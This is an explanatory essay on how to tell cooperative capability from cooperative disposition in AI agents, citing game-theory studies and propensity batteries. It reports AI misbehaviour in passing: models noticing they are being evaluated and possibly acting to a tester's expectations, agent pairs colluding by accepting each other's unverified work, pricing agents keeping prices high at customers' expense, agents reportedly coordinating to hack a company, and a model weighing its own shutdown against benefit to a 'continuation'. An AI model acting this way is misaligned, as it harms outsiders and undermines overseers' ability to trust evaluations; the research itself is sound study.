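It is hard to tell whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, because it may notice without saying so. Perrault and Wilder searched the models' reasoning and stated reasons for any mention of an evaluation or simulation. GLM 5.3 mentioned one in 19 percent of responses in the basic setting, and in only 46 percent when it was told outright that this was an evaluation. GPT Sol 5.6 did so in four of 400 responses across all settings, although the researchers could see only summaries of its reasoning.

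A model that misreads the game can also look kind, which may have happened when GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in a game that was nearly one-shot. A model that cooperates automatically will pass a control game in which cooperating is always the better move, so that control won't detect it. A useful second control would be a game where the move that sounds cooperative leaves both players worse off. K would avoid that move if it understood the payoffs.

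Agents can also keep cooperating after the incentive to do so ends. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language models that had settled into accepting each other's unverified work, which their reward favored. Some pairs kept doing this after he told them that the reward had stopped. Erasing their memory ended the behavior in every case, which suggests that they were continuing a pattern from their shared history rather than acting out of goodwill.

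A low one-shot score is ambiguous too. Consider an agent that gives its partner's points a weight of 0.3. By its own valuation, it gains 8.8 points from cooperating if the partner cooperates and loses 5.5 if the partner defects, so it should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is above about 38 percent. Below that, it will defect every time, even though it cares a good deal about its partner.

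### Measuring capability and disposition separately

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* defines cooperative capabilities as what a system can do and cooperative propensities, or dispositions, as what it tends to do. A disposition in this sense need not involve kindness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts caring more about future rewards as a disposition, and this would make even a selfish agent more cooperative.

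Some evaluations are explicitly meant to measure capability. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests agents in situations where they can reach their own goals only by finding mutual gains, so Agent S could do very well.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that models may cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals, which could give false reassurance. It proposes testing narrower properties one at a time, each in many different tasks. These properties include whether an agent gives up material payoff to help others, how it values later rewards, whether it can predict others' responses, whether it keeps commitments that now leave it worse off, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would then check whether these properties predict what happens in whole games.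 S and K would have clearly different profiles, even where their overall cooperation rates were the same.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to measure such tendencies. They use questions easy enough that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a tendency than a lack of skill. In ordinary ability tests, more ability always helps, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Their model therefore gives each question a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the chance that a system with tendency θ answers well is

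1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ−*l*))) × 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*u*−θ))),

where *a* sets how sharply the chance changes near the limits. It is highest midway between them. Tendencies estimated from one set of questions predicted behavior on other tasks, but the four that the researchers studied, such as risk aversion, did not include cooperation.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies. It treats altruism (valuing other players' gains), cooperativeness (preferring joint outcomes) and competitiveness (preferring to do better than others) as separate tendencies, so an agent can be both cooperative and competitive, as in a team sport. The battery includes questions and scoring rules but no results for any model yet. A second language model labeled each question with the range of tendencies it called for. Its labels matched the intended range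 exactly 31 percent of the time and were within one level at both ends 83 percent of the time.

User pressure can reveal tendencies that a polite request does not. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, asked seven models to help one side in local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request to fake a consensus. But when the user just asked for sharper framing and brief caveats, it gave opponents' concerns much less space, and its score for preserving dissent fell from 5.0 to 2.8 out of 5. A test using only requests to fake a consensus would have missed this. The study had only ten scenarios and relied mainly on a Claude model to grade the answers.

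### Does the motive matter?

For a partner in a long relationship, reliability can matter more than kindness. In the repeated game above, the Grim partner earns slightly more per round with the selfish agent S (about 47.0 points) than with K (45.1), because S rarely breaks the arrangement. People can likewise trade with someone who keeps agreements even if they don't know why she keeps them.

K's kindness also makes it easy to exploit. A partner who always defects against K earns 47.5 points per round, compared with 44.4 for one who always cooperates. Selfish partners would therefore learn to defect, leaving K with only 13.3 points per round. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, and it doubts that anyone would deploy an agent so easy to exploit.

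One could define a disposition as just how an agent behaves across enough situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define propensities as systematic tendencies in behavior, which requires no claim about inner motives. Perrault and Wilder make a related point about models that may be acting as a tester appears to expect. They write that "the behavior itself is ultimately what counts" once models have significant effects on the real world.

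Even on this reasonable view, a single score can't establish an agent's disposition. S and K behave differently in one-shot games, so they have different dispositions under this definition too. A tester who has seen only the repeated game has sampled too few situations to know which agent she is dealing with. The motive, whatever one calls it, matters because it helps predict what happens when the incentives change. In a one-shot game, a partner who cooperates earns an average of 44.4 points with K but only 12.4 with S.

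### When cooperation harms outsiders

In most experiments, nobody outside the game loses when the players cooperate, but in markets somebody often does. Skilled petrol station managers may keep prices high at their customers' expense, and software can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes concerns about autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude.

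Qualities that raise cooperation scores may also make collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which sellers who differ in patience find it harder to sustain high prices, because the less patient one has more to gain from undercutting. Two agents that both value the future highly would find it easier to keep prices up, and would probably also score well on cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

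Kindness towards a partner doesn't protect outsiders either. If K sold petrol, its concern for the rival station would make it reluctant to cut prices, unless it also cared about drivers. Cooperation can harm outsiders in other ways too. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. To learn how an agent treats outsiders, researchers have to include a third party in the game who loses when the players cooperate.

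### How far does the comparison with people go?

Different motives can produce the same score in any agent, human or artificial. The finding that people with higher reasoning scores often cooperate more in repeated games is much less likely to carry over to AI models. The Warwick students had not been trained to cooperate in experiments, whereas developers deliberately shape how their models treat others. A more capable model can therefore be more or less cooperative, depending on what its developers reward.

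Incentives also differ. Students take their earnings home, while a model receives points it can't spend. Perrault and Wilder note that it is unclear what models want, if anything, and that researchers may have to rely on the models' willingness to play along. A model that gives points away may therefore not be giving up anything it values.

It is also unclear who counts as another player. Perrault and Wilder told GPT Sol 5.6 that the other model was an exact duplicate of its own conversation so far. GPT Sol 5.6 usually agreed to be shut down so that the duplicate could have 10,000 extra credits when the prompt called the duplicate its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". Human experiments have no equivalent. This blurs the line between S and K, because an agent that regards its partner as itself can help that partner without being generous.

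Models may also make different kinds of errors than people do. The calculation for S and K treats slips as independent, which is a fair approximation for a distracted student. But a model that misreads a prompt may misread it the same way every time, and so may all its copies. Running the test a thousand times would then give a precise score that reflects the misreading rather than the model's disposition.

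Finally, the same model can play a selfish or a generous character on request, so its score partly reflects the prompt. Perrault and Wilder expect future models to have steadier dispositions, because developers will want agents that behave consistently in long-running work. Tests of motive would then reveal more. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, says in its *Measurement Research Agenda* that it is fairly uncertain whether methods or insights from today's models will transfer to later ones.
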